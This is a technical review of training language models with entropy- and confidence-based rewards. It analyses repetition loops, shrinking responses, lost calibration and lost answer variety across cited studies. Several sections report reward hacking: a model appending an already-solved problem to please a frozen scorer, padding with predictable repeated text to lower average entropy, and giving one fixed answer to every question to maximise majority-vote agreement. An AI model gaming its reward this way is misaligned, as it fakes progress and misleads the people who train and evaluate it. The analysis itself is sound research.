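Language models produced loops long before anyone trained them to minimize entropy. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) called this kind of problem "neural text degeneration" in the title of an early paper. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read text from images, describes a loop as a state where one token or sequence dominates the next-token distribution and repeats indefinitely. Its survey of earlier research finds no single cause, but one recurring explanation is self-reinforcement, in which each repetition makes another more likely.

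The training data is part of the reason. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and repetition in a model's output. When they selectively blocked the model's attention to repeated words during training, its output became much less repetitive. Human writing contains lists, refrains and tables, so a phrase that has just appeared several times is more likely to appear again.

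A simple calculation shows how quickly repetition can build up. Suppose a model has just written "The answer is 12." and assumes that 1 passage in 1,000 is repetitive and the rest are ordinary. The last sentence appears again with a probability of 99% in repetitive text and 1% in ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model's next sentence is a repetition is about 1% at first, 10% after one repetition, 90% after two, and 99% after three. Real language models learn from text with the same kind of pattern, though they do not carry out this calculation explicitly.

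When the model has a 99% chance of repeating a sentence, the choice between repeating it and doing something else has an entropy of about 0.06 nats. If the sentence has ten tokens and the other nine are nearly certain once it has begun, the average is about 0.006 nats per token. Very few useful sentences are that predictable. An ordinary model falls into loops by accident, but under a reward for low average entropy, a rollout that contains a loop can outscore the rest of its group, and training then makes loops more common.

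This incentive doesn't always have the expected effect. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, by Zhao, Kang and colleagues, reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format. Training it with self-certainty sharply reduced the nonsense, shortened its responses and raised its MATH-500 score from 9.0% to 53.0%. The larger Qwen2.5-3B wrote longer responses as training went on, and these were longer than with GRPO and answer checking. The extra length was apparently not just padding, since the model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after GRPO on the same mathematics questions. Both self-certainty runs used a KL penalty of 0.005.

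### Padding to please a frozen scorer

The same paper contains a clear case of padding. In most confidence-based training, the model being trained also computes the reward, so the scorer changes as the model trains. Zhao and colleagues compared this with using a frozen copy of the starting model to compute self-certainty. Each update used 224 responses.

With the frozen scorer, responses suddenly became much longer around step 100, and validation accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to answer the question and then append a different, already solved problem. The frozen scorer assigned high self-certainty to the added text, which raised the average for the whole response. Neither the jump in length nor the collapse occurred with the scorer that changed during training.

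One possible explanation is that the benefit of padding depends on the gap in score between the added text and the rest of the response. A frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score, so the gap stays as large as it was at the start. If the scorer is the model being trained, it also becomes more confident about the original solution, which reduces the advantage of the added problem. For example, padding with an entropy of 0.05 nats helps a lot when the solution averages 0.30 nats, but hardly at all when it averages 0.06.

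Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Their experiment supports that conclusion for the trick of appending a solved problem, over the length of that run, but it doesn't rule out other changes in length under self-certainty. In a later programming study by Jin and colleagues, which Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song from the earlier group co-wrote, self-certainty with an updated scorer produced some of the shortest responses.

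### Programming responses shrink by almost nine tenths

Jin and colleagues tracked response length as they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1. They used 6,753 programming problems and limited each response to 8,192 tokens. The ranges in the table cover self-certainty, token entropy, trajectory entropy and probability disparity.

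| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | GRPO with test cases, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | About 7,300 | 731–1,049 | About 5,300 |
| Reasoning-token density | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Training with the certainty rewards made responses 86% to 90% shorter. All four rewards are averages, so the most likely cause is that the model removed uncertain reasoning. GRPO also shortened responses, by about 27%, while accuracy improved. The untrained model's average response length was already close to the limit, so it probably ran out of space on many problems, and some shortening was useful.

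The figures for reasoning tokens are harder to interpret because the main text calls them a density and the appendix calls them a count. If they are densities, the total number of reasoning words fell to between 3% and 6% of its original level. If they are counts per response, the total fell but the rate rose from fewer than 2 per 1,000 tokens to at least 4. The model wrote far less reasoning in either case, but the figures support the claim that the remaining text had become less reflective only if they are densities.

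The paper describes the repetition as severe but doesn't define the ratio. If it is the share of repeated text, then at least 97% of the text at step 100 was not repeated, and the shortening of responses was the bigger change. Repetition was worse when Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems they also used for testing. There, the ratio reached 0.18 with the probability disparity reward and stayed below 0.05 with the other three rewards.

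At step 80, raising the token limit at test time from about 8,000 to 16,000 improved the GRPO model's AIME 2024 score from 25.2% to 28.6%. Models trained with certainty rewards stopped benefiting from the higher limit later in training because their responses ended long before either limit.

Larger models also wrote shorter responses, though not to the same extent. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B followed much the same path as the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With Qwen3-4B, responses stayed longer under self-certainty and token entropy than under the other two rewards. Those two rewards also produced better results, with self-certainty scoring 41.5% on one LiveCodeBench set, above GRPO's 34.6%. A stronger model may keep more of its reasoning because it is already confident in much of it, but the experiment doesn't rule out other differences between the models as the cause.

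### Responses that run to the limit

The appendix to the same study describes a very different ending. Jin and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per question and report these lengths at the end of training:

| Reward | 16 rollouts | 12 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | About 8,100 tokens (step 160) | Under 1,400 | Under 1,400 |
| Trajectory entropy | About 8,000 (step 170) | 1,080 | 1,340 |
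| Probability disparity | About 8,180 (step 150) | 950 | 1,380 |
| Self-certainty | 607 (step 200) | About 3,000–3,200 | About 3,000–3,200 |

The main experiment also used sixteen rollouts, and its responses were short at step 100 under all four rewards. Its other settings match too, as do the peak accuracies for token entropy and trajectory entropy, so these are probably the same runs. If they are, the responses shrank to about 1,000 tokens by step 100 and then grew roughly eightfold over the next 50 to 70 steps.

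The paper never describes such a reversal. For token entropy, the appendix reports only that response length increased from 7,290 to about 8,100 tokens, which suggests steady growth. The paper attributes the difference between runs that end with long responses and those that end with short ones to the strength of the training signal at different rollout counts. The published numbers aren't enough to determine which account is right.

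Other results also fit the idea of two stages. The average token surprisal, which the paper calls trajectory entropy, was between 0.10 and 0.21 at step 100, when responses were short. It had fallen to about 0.005 in the long responses from training with trajectory entropy and probability disparity. Jin and colleagues restarted training from step 105 with GRPO. For probability disparity, they report that length slowly increased from there, which suggests that the saved model was still writing short responses.

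With three passes over each batch of rollouts instead of one, responses in the probability-disparity run reached about 8,150 tokens by step 79. The token-entropy run with three passes also ended near the limit. The additional updates may have moved these models through the same stages sooner. The self-certainty runs with 12 and 8 rollouts lasted at most 80 steps. If the corresponding entropy runs were similarly brief, they may have stopped while responses were still short.

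Responses may shrink before they become repetitive because cutting uncertain steps quickly improves an averaged reward. A model can only cut so much, and after that, adding very predictable text is one of the few ways left to improve the average. Even when average entropy is down to 0.13 nats per token, a loop at 0.005 nats per token lowers it further.

Some runs don't fit this pattern. Responses under trajectory entropy with three passes were still about 1,340 tokens long at step 103, and responses under self-certainty remained short even at step 200. Jin and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the response length at every step for each 16-rollout run and a few of the long responses.

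Long responses could still be correct. The 16-rollout runs that ended with responses near the length limit solved between 13.3% and 13.9% of the problems. The model may have written a working program first and then filled the remaining space, as in the padding example and the frozen-scorer experiment. But the token-entropy model trained with three passes over each batch solved only 8.3%, so in that run the programs themselves had probably become worse.

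### Three failures in mathematics

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five rewards and links the type of failure more closely to the form of the reward. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for one pass through about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a limit of 7,168 tokens per response. They tuned the settings separately for each reward, so poor settings are a less likely explanation for the differences.

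Using the product of token probabilities led to very short responses. The model became more confident as its answers became too brief, which is expected because adding a token can never increase the product.

Minimizing token entropy or trajectory entropy led to repetition. Both measures are averages, and He and colleagues explain that repeating highly probable tokens lowers the average as effectively as solving the problem confidently. In their account, the models padded their responses with repetitive text while entropy kept falling.

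Self-certainty and the majority-vote reward caused a slower decline without either of these extremes. The reason is fairly clear for majority voting, where length affects the reward only if a response reaches the limit without giving an answer and so earns nothing. For self-certainty, He and colleagues suggest that comparing each distribution with a uniform one sharpens less aggressively, but this comparison of rewards doesn't test that explanation separately.

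They also suggest that replacing the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities would probably reduce the bias towards short text. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log-probability, so it ranks responses in the same order as the trajectory-entropy reward, which failed through repetition in the same experiment. The change would remove the direct advantage of short responses but would let the model raise its reward by padding them.

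The reward formula doesn't fully determine how a model degenerates. The two entropy rewards produced repetition in He and colleagues' mathematics runs, which used eight rollouts by default, but short responses in Jin and colleagues' programming runs with the same number. Self-certainty was among the most stable rewards in mathematics, but in programming it produced the shortest responses by the end. The starting models may explain part of this difference. Jin and colleagues began with a reasoning model whose responses, at about 7,300 tokens each, contained a lot of uncertain text that training could remove. He and colleagues began with a base model that hadn't been trained to write long solutions. One pass through their data also took about 250 steps, longer than most of the programming runs, so the two studies may have observed different stages of a similar process.

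### Rewarding brevity alone

A shorter response can be a real improvement, especially when the model would otherwise reach the token limit before finishing. To separate this effect from that of confidence, Zhang, Cheng and Chu compared five rewards that treat length and confidence differently, including a length penalty that ignores confidence. They trained on the same 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per question, no KL penalty and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt over six mathematics benchmarks, where p is again the next-token distribution and T is the response length.

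| Training reward | Formula | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Correct answers | – | 51.0 | 62.6 |
| Length penalty | −T/T_max | 52.7 | 63.1 |
| Summed entropy | −Σ H(p) | 52.2 | 60.7 |
| Summed Rényi entropy | Σ log Σ p² | 52.1 | 59.9 |
| Average entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p) | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Summed collision probability | Σ Σ p² | Collapsed | Collapsed |

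The Rényi version penalizes length less than ordinary entropy does because its penalty is smaller for nearly certain tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the penalty is 0.020 nats instead of 0.056. Collision probability instead rewards longer responses, because each token adds a positive amount. A response of 1,000 tokens, each chosen between two equally likely options, receives a total reward of 500, while a response of 400 completely certain tokens receives 400. Both models deteriorated from the beginning of training with this reward.

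The 8-billion-parameter model's scores fall steadily as the length penalty weakens. Training with the length penalty alone produces higher scores than training with any of the confidence measures, and slightly higher scores than training with the correct answers. Zhang, Cheng and Chu conclude that penalizing length is more effective than penalizing uncertainty.

The 4,000-token limit explains much of this result. Before training, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, which is unlikely to reflect its mathematical ability. The Qwen3 models wrote long chains of reasoning in these tests, and many responses probably stopped before reaching an answer. Doubling the limit without any training raised the larger model's chance of solving a problem in at least one of five attempts from 53.4% to 67.5%. Training with the length penalty under the original limit had raised it to 71.5%. Most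 of the apparent improvement in reasoning could therefore come from finishing the answer within the limit.

Zhang, Cheng and Chu also suspected this and repeated the training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The Rényi version then averaged 68.9% on the first attempt, the length penalty 67.8%, summed entropy 67.7% and average entropy 64.8%. The length penalty's lead over average entropy shrank from 7.4 points to 3.0. Some advantage remained, so avoiding cut-offs may not be the whole explanation, although longer responses could still have reached the 8,000-token limit.

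Some of the early gains from EM-RL may have come from helping models finish their responses, because the original token-entropy reward also favoured brevity. This would be consistent with the drop in formatting errors described earlier. However, the average-entropy reward also improved both Qwen models without directly penalising length, so rewarding brevity isn't necessary for a gain.

The benefit also depends on the starting model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all the unsupervised rewards, including the length penalty, made performance worse from the start. On a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the length penalty raised the average only from 43.9% to 44.7%, and performance collapsed soon afterwards. Shortening responses helps when the model already has a good solution but takes too long to reach it.

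All these scores come from the point in training where validation accuracy was highest. Zhang, Cheng and Chu stopped there because every unsupervised reward eventually led to collapse. A penalty based only on length gives its highest reward to an empty response, so it still rewards shortening responses that are already short enough to finish.

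## Lost calibration and confident wrong answers

Entropy minimization uses a model's confidence to separate good responses from bad ones, but prolonged training makes that confidence less reliable. A trained model can assign near-total confidence to nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. Accuracy scores don't show this change because they measure only how many answers are right.

### Calibration and discrimination

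A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Either property can change without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) defines as follows. Researchers sort N answers into groups with similar confidence and compute

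ECE = Σ (n/N) |a − c|,

where n is the number of answers in a group, a is the share that are right, and c is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 65 right. Further training changes none of its answers but makes it more confident in all of them.

| Group | Answers | Right | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
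| More confident | 50 | 42 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Less confident | 50 | 23 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Average confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.98. Before training, the two groups are overconfident by 0.04 and 0.06, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05. After training, they are overconfident by 0.15 and 0.51, for an ECE of 0.33.

Discrimination, measured by the rank-biserial correlation, is 0.42 both before and after. Across all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the correlation is the share in which the right answer has higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong answer does. Of the 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,134 and the wrong answer in 184, and the rest are ties. Conversely, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.65 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

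Real systems also show this separation. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compared two methods of training a model to estimate its own uncertainty on grade-school mathematics. With either method, the model ranked a right answer above a wrong one in about 67% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, but the calibration errors were 3% for one method and 33% for the other.

Lost calibration is easier to repair than lost discrimination. With some labelled answers, an engineer can fit a rule that converts a confidence of 0.99 back to 0.84 and 0.97 back to 0.46. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) lists several standard techniques of this kind for classification tasks. This rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't restore lost discrimination.

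Discrimination also matters more than calibration for training. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the rollouts for a question, so an equal rise in confidence across all rollouts doesn't affect the update. The update favors wrong answers when incorrect rollouts get higher rewards than correct ones for the same question.

### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

Researchers measure confidence in three ways, and the results can differ. Entropy rewards act on token probability, which comes directly from the next-token distributions. Agreement is the share of sampled responses that reach the same final answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is.

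Different ways of measuring a model's confidence in the same answer can give different results. Suppose a model writes "8 × 7 = 54, so the answer is". The next token will almost certainly be 54, because the model is repeating a number it has just written. But if it answers the question ten times and gets 56 in six of them, at most four of the answers can be 54, so the agreement on 54 is at most 0.4. If asked how confident it is in 54 as a percentage, the model might write 90%.

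High agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case of two possible answers, where the most likely answer is wrong whenever fewer than half of the model's responses are right. Sampling more responses then makes the majority vote less likely to be right. If each response has a 0.4 probability of being right, a majority vote over nine responses is right about 27% of the time, and a vote over 33 only about 12%.

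Training can make stated confidence more accurate, but the successful methods use correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for being right and for stating a confidence that matches its chance of being right. Under a squared-error penalty, for example, an answer with a 65% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.23 if the model states 0.65 and 0.34 if it states 0.98. Certainty rewards have no such optimum at the true probability, because they keep rising as the model becomes more confident. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trained stated confidence with GRPO, and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

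No study appears to have reported ECE for a model trained only on an entropy or certainty reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists overconfidence as an eventual effect of entropy minimization, but the direct evidence is limited to measurements of average confidence and discrimination.

### Right and wrong programs at step 105

Jin and colleagues measured confidence most directly, using token probabilities. By step 100 of their programming runs, the four certainty rewards had raised the probability of a typical sampled token from about 0.35 to between 0.81 and 0.90. GRPO with test cases raised it to only about 0.40, even though it produced the more accurate model.

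At step 105, a model trained with self-certainty and one trained with GRPO each generated eight solutions to every LiveCodeBench problem. Four certainty measures were used to compare the confidence of solutions that passed the tests with that of solutions that failed. Training with self-certainty had raised confidence in both groups. On every measure, the rank-biserial correlation between confidence and correctness was weaker than under GRPO, so confidence was less useful for picking out working programs. The models trained with token entropy, trajectory entropy and probability disparity showed the same pattern.

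Jin and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to a uniform rise in confidence, but this can't be the full explanation, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, as in the worked example. The two models must also order the solutions differently, with more failed programs ranking above working ones.

Response length might account for some of the difference. The GRPO model wrote long responses, and a failed attempt could include many uncertain changes of approach. Responses were much shorter after certainty training, so they would lack most of the hesitation that had marked failed attempts. Jin and colleagues didn't test this by comparing solutions of similar length.

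The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so the difference may arise because GRPO strengthened the correlation, not because training on self-certainty weakened it. It also pools solutions from all the problems. A model can score well on a pooled comparison just by being more confident on easy problems, but GRPO's update depends on how solutions to the same problem rank against each other. The correlation within each problem would be a better test of whether correct solutions still get higher rewards.

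*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports the opposite result for mathematics. On MATH-500, self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better in the model trained on self-certainty than in the one trained with GRPO, although the self-certainty model was more confident overall. The two papers' results may differ because of the starting models or the KL penalty, which Jin and colleagues left out. The separation may also improve while a model is learning to finish and format its answers, then get worse with further training. Measuring it at regular intervals in a single run would test this.

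### Lowering entropy when the answers are known

An experiment that rewarded correct answers gives clearer evidence about the effect of entropy itself. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and answer checking, and added an entropy term with a weight of −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. A negative weight rewards low entropy, and a positive weight rewards high entropy. The paper measured confidence as the average log-probability per token.

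Before training, right answers generally had higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a reward for low entropy strengthened both effects, while adding a reward for high entropy weakened them, especially at the larger of its two weights. Across the four runs, lower entropy went with higher confidence and a smaller gap. This suggests that pushing entropy down contributes to overconfidence even when the main reward is for correct answers.

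The gap between the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers is closer to a measure of discrimination (how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones) than of calibration, though the paper describes the narrower gap as poorer calibration. It is also unreliable as a measure of discrimination. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so the gap tends to shrink as confidence rises. If right answers go from −0.5 to −0.05 and wrong ones from −1.0 to −0.10, the gap shrinks by 90% even though every right answer still ranks above every wrong one. A rank correlation would show whether the model had lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

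### When confidence does track accuracy

The case for confidence rewards rests on evidence that confidence and accuracy go together. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* shows the two rising together during training with the token-entropy reward, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AMC competition problems and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, and presents this as support for using confidence as a reward.

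Two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated over time, regardless of how they relate at any one step. If confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.80 to 0.90 while accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.55 to 0.60, the correlation is perfect, but overconfidence grows from 0.20 to 0.30. The plots show that training on confidence improved accuracy in those runs, but not that confident answers were more likely to be right.

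A second analysis in the paper addresses that question more directly by measuring the correlation between low entropy and accuracy before training, on three data sets and for different parts of each response. The correlation was much higher for the last part of the response than for the first, but it was low for the tokens of the final answer alone. The paper concludes that the probabilities of those tokens are poorly calibrated. This result conflicts with the claim in its introduction that the correlation is strongest near the end of the reasoning and especially for the final answer.

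The low correlation for the answer tokens makes sense if they mostly repeat a result from the previous line, as in the multiplication example. The beginning of a response often restates the question, which a model can do equally well whether or not it then solves the problem. Uncertainty about the method or the arithmetic would appear in the steps in between. But the token-entropy reward averages over the whole response, so many of the tokens it counts have little connection with correctness.

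*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) did find early tokens informative. It measured self-certainty at each reasoning step, without training the models, and found that correct solutions had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. Wrong solutions became steadily less certain and often ran to the maximum length. Differences in problem difficulty could explain much of this pattern, because a model is likely to start an easy problem more confidently and finish it sooner.

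Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask under what conditions falling entropy should accompany progress towards the right answer. They study the entropy of the final answer given the reasoning so far. They estimate it by sampling many continuations and measuring how much their answers vary, so it is a measure of agreement.

The paper first proves that lowering the entropy of a model's answer doesn't necessarily make the right answer more probable. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.4 and 0.2. After one more line of reasoning, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The entropy has fallen from 1.05 to 0.52 nats, but the right answer is now a quarter as likely. The assumption in the paper's title rules this out on average by requiring that steps that lower the answer's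 entropy increase the log-probability of the right answer in expectation.

Testing this at every step would take too much computation, so they measured a simpler correlation at several points in each response. The correlation is positive if the right answer becomes more probable as the entropy of the answer falls, and negative if it becomes less probable. They tested sixteen models, and the table gives results for some of them on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and competition algebra (MATH).

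| Model | GSM8K | ARC | MATH algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-7B | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

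Instruction tuning strengthens the relationship between certainty and correctness. The base versions of LLaMA and Gemma often become more certain as the right answer becomes less likely. Qwen's base models, by contrast, already have strong positive coefficients on the easier tests. These patterns fit the findings that unsupervised rewards work better on Qwen than on Llama, and that a Llama base model collapses sooner than its fine-tuned counterpart. One exception is the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a coefficient of 0.76 on GSM8K but gained at most one point from the EM training of Agarwal and colleagues.

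Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute the low scores on MATH to problems too hard for the models. That is plausible for small general-purpose models but less so for the DeepSeek model, whose training focused on long mathematical reasoning. The scores may instead be low because many continuations never reached an answer. The researchers counted all unreadable outputs as a single "null" answer. If more and more continuations were counted this way, the entropy would fall and the right answer would become less probable, even if the reasoning was sound.

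These coefficients describe models before any entropy minimization. Training on confidence changes the model that produces both the confidence and the answers, so a strong initial correlation may not last.

### Training on one problem at a time

Training a model on a single problem shows how it becomes confident in a wrong answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems picked at random from MATH-500. The reward was trajectory entropy, so confidence here means token probability. Each run lasted 100 passes over its problem, with eight rollouts per pass.

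They tracked two things. One was whether the model's greedy answer was right, where greedy means choosing the most likely token at every position instead of sampling. The other was whether the rollout with the highest reward was right. They describe eight of the problems in detail:

| Problem IDs | Greedy answer | Highest-reward rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 262, 146, 258 | Right throughout | Right throughout |
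| 222, 422 | Wrong throughout | Almost always wrong |
| 76, 131 | Wrong, then right | Usually right |
| 420 | Right, then wrong | Alternated between right and wrong |

Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, for a net gain of one problem. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it started with. Confidence also ended higher on the three problems that changed.

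Training can change the greedy answer because choosing the most likely token at each position doesn't always produce the response with the highest average log-probability. Suppose one opening token has a probability of 0.55 and the nine tokens after it have 0.6 each, while another opening token has 0.45 and the nine after it have 0.95 each. Greedy decoding takes the first opening, but that response has an average log-probability of −0.52, compared with −0.13 for the other. The second response gets the higher reward, so training eventually makes it the greedy one. If it contains the right answer, the model improves.

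He and colleagues conclude that training amplifies a model's existing preferences and rarely corrects them. The results support this for one small base model. However, 25 problems are too few to establish how often corrections happen, because three changes in 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 30%.

The effect on calibration depends on whether the model settles on the right answer. As it settles on one answer to a problem, its confidence approaches 1. Accuracy also approaches 1 if that answer is right, so calibration improves, but it approaches 0 if the answer is wrong. If a model gave the same answer to each question every time, agreement among its answers would be 1 on every question, and the ECE would equal the share of questions it got wrong. Such a model would have an ECE of 0.35 if it settled on the right answer to 65% of questions.

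### Wrong training answers that help elsewhere

Making a model surer of a wrong answer to one problem doesn't necessarily harm its answers to others. He et al. chose six MATH-500 problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each, with the same settings as before. They then tested every copy on two untrained problems, numbers 76 and 131. The starting model got both wrong, but after training, all six copies answered both correctly under greedy decoding.

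The choice of test problems limits what this result can establish. Problems 76 and 131 are the same two that changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model's most confident rollouts on those problems were already usually right, so a general increase in sharpness may have been enough to correct the greedy answer, even if the six training problems taught the model nothing about the test problems.

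He and colleagues call the test problems out-of-distribution, but they come from the same benchmark as the training problems. They also didn't test the six copies on problems that the starting model got right. Problem 420, which changed from right to wrong under direct training, would have been a useful check on whether the same sharpening could make the model get an unseen problem wrong. The experiment shows that training on a wrong answer doesn't have to damage everything else, but it doesn't show how often such training helps.

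A larger experiment used 32 problems and the majority-vote reward, so confidence here means agreement among the votes. He et al. sampled 64 responses to each candidate problem and kept problems where the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. In the first few training steps, one or two of the votes were still for the right answer. After 100 steps none were, and agreement kept rising towards 1. The model was therefore becoming certain of wrong answers on almost all its training problems, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

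Formatting answers better or finishing responses more often could produce such gains even when the reward doesn't use correct answers, although He and colleagues don't measure how much these contributed. The improvement also supports the earlier conclusion that collapse involves changes shared by many problems, rather than a simple accumulation of wrong labels.

### The same answer to every question

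Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found an extreme change of that kind in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a study of majority voting. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with 32 rollouts for each of 16 questions per step and a KL penalty of 0.001. Accuracy on separate competition problems at first rose about as fast as in a run that used correct answers in the reward. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the other run continued to improve.

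The fall coincided with a sudden rise in the majority-vote reward and in the KL divergence from the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues read the collapsed model's responses and found essentially random tokens followed by a fixed final answer that hardly depended on the question. The reward was at its maximum because all the rollouts agreed on that answer.

This outcome goes beyond the sharpening theorem, which predicts that the model will settle on its initial majority answer to each question separately. Giving one answer to every question also earns the maximum reward, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model will tend to do this when it is easier than solving the problems. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, learning one fixed ending can raise agreement on thousands of questions at once.

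The collapsed model's confidence also depends on how it is measured. Its sampled answers almost always agree and are nearly always wrong, so its ECE would be close to 1 if agreement were the measure. Token entropy would instead show high uncertainty, because most of the model's text is random. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the tokens before it. A token-entropy or trajectory-entropy reward would penalize the random text, so a model trained on either would have to fail differently, such as through the predictable repetition that He and colleagues observed.

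## Falling pass@k and the loss of variety

Many systems sample several responses and keep the best one, such as a program that passes its tests, but this doesn't help if the model gives the same answer every time. Researchers measure success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Entropy minimization can raise accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering pass@k, because it makes rare answers rarer, including correct ones.

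### How pass@1 and pass@k can move apart

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they sample n responses, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no correct one. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups and 56 contain no correct response, so the estimate is 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 0.49. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator above, which Jin and colleagues use, is unbiased for any k up to n.

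Suppose a test has one easy problem, which the model solves with probability 0.60, and one hard problem, which it solves with probability 0.05. Training raises the first probability to 0.95 and cuts the second to 0.001. The table gives the average over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k before | pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.501 |
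| 8 | 0.668 | 0.504 |
| 64 | 0.981 | 0.531 |

The trained model scores higher than the untrained one with one or two attempts per problem, and lower with three or more. Pass@1 counts a change in the probability of success equally on either problem, so the 0.35 gained on the easy one outweighs the 0.049 lost on the hard one. With 64 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the easy problem, so the difference in score depends almost entirely on the hard one. The trained model would need about 3,300 attempts at the hard problem to match the untrained model's chance of solving it in 64.

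Sharpening produces this pattern whenever the right answer is the model's most likely answer on some problems and an unlikely one on others. The pattern can't be seen in a benchmark score based on one response per question. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, for instance, evaluates mainly with one greedy response per question.

### Why majority voting stops helping

Majority voting over several samples also depends on variety. If a model is right 60% of the time and all its wrong answers coincide, a vote over nine responses is right about 73% of the time. Once training has raised single-response accuracy to 95%, a vote can add at most five points, and it adds nothing when all responses are identical. The sharpening theorem leads to the same conclusion, because a model that always gives its initial majority answer already has whatever accuracy a vote would have added.

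Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, report an extreme case of this loss of variety. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a majority-vote reward on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it on the same problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two scores can be equal only if the model solves each problem either every time or never. It solved five problems in all 32 sampled responses and the other 25 in none. The 8-billion-parameter model started at 12.0% and 39.4% and ended at 20.0% on both measures, or six problems. Taking a majority vote or sampling more responses could not noticeably improve either model's final scores.

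An experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* seems to show the opposite. After majority-vote training on a small competition set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 68.1% right on a single attempt, while the untrained model got 50.8% with a vote over 1,024 responses. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. He et al. conclude that the training not only makes answers consistent but also lets the model solve a broader range of problems.

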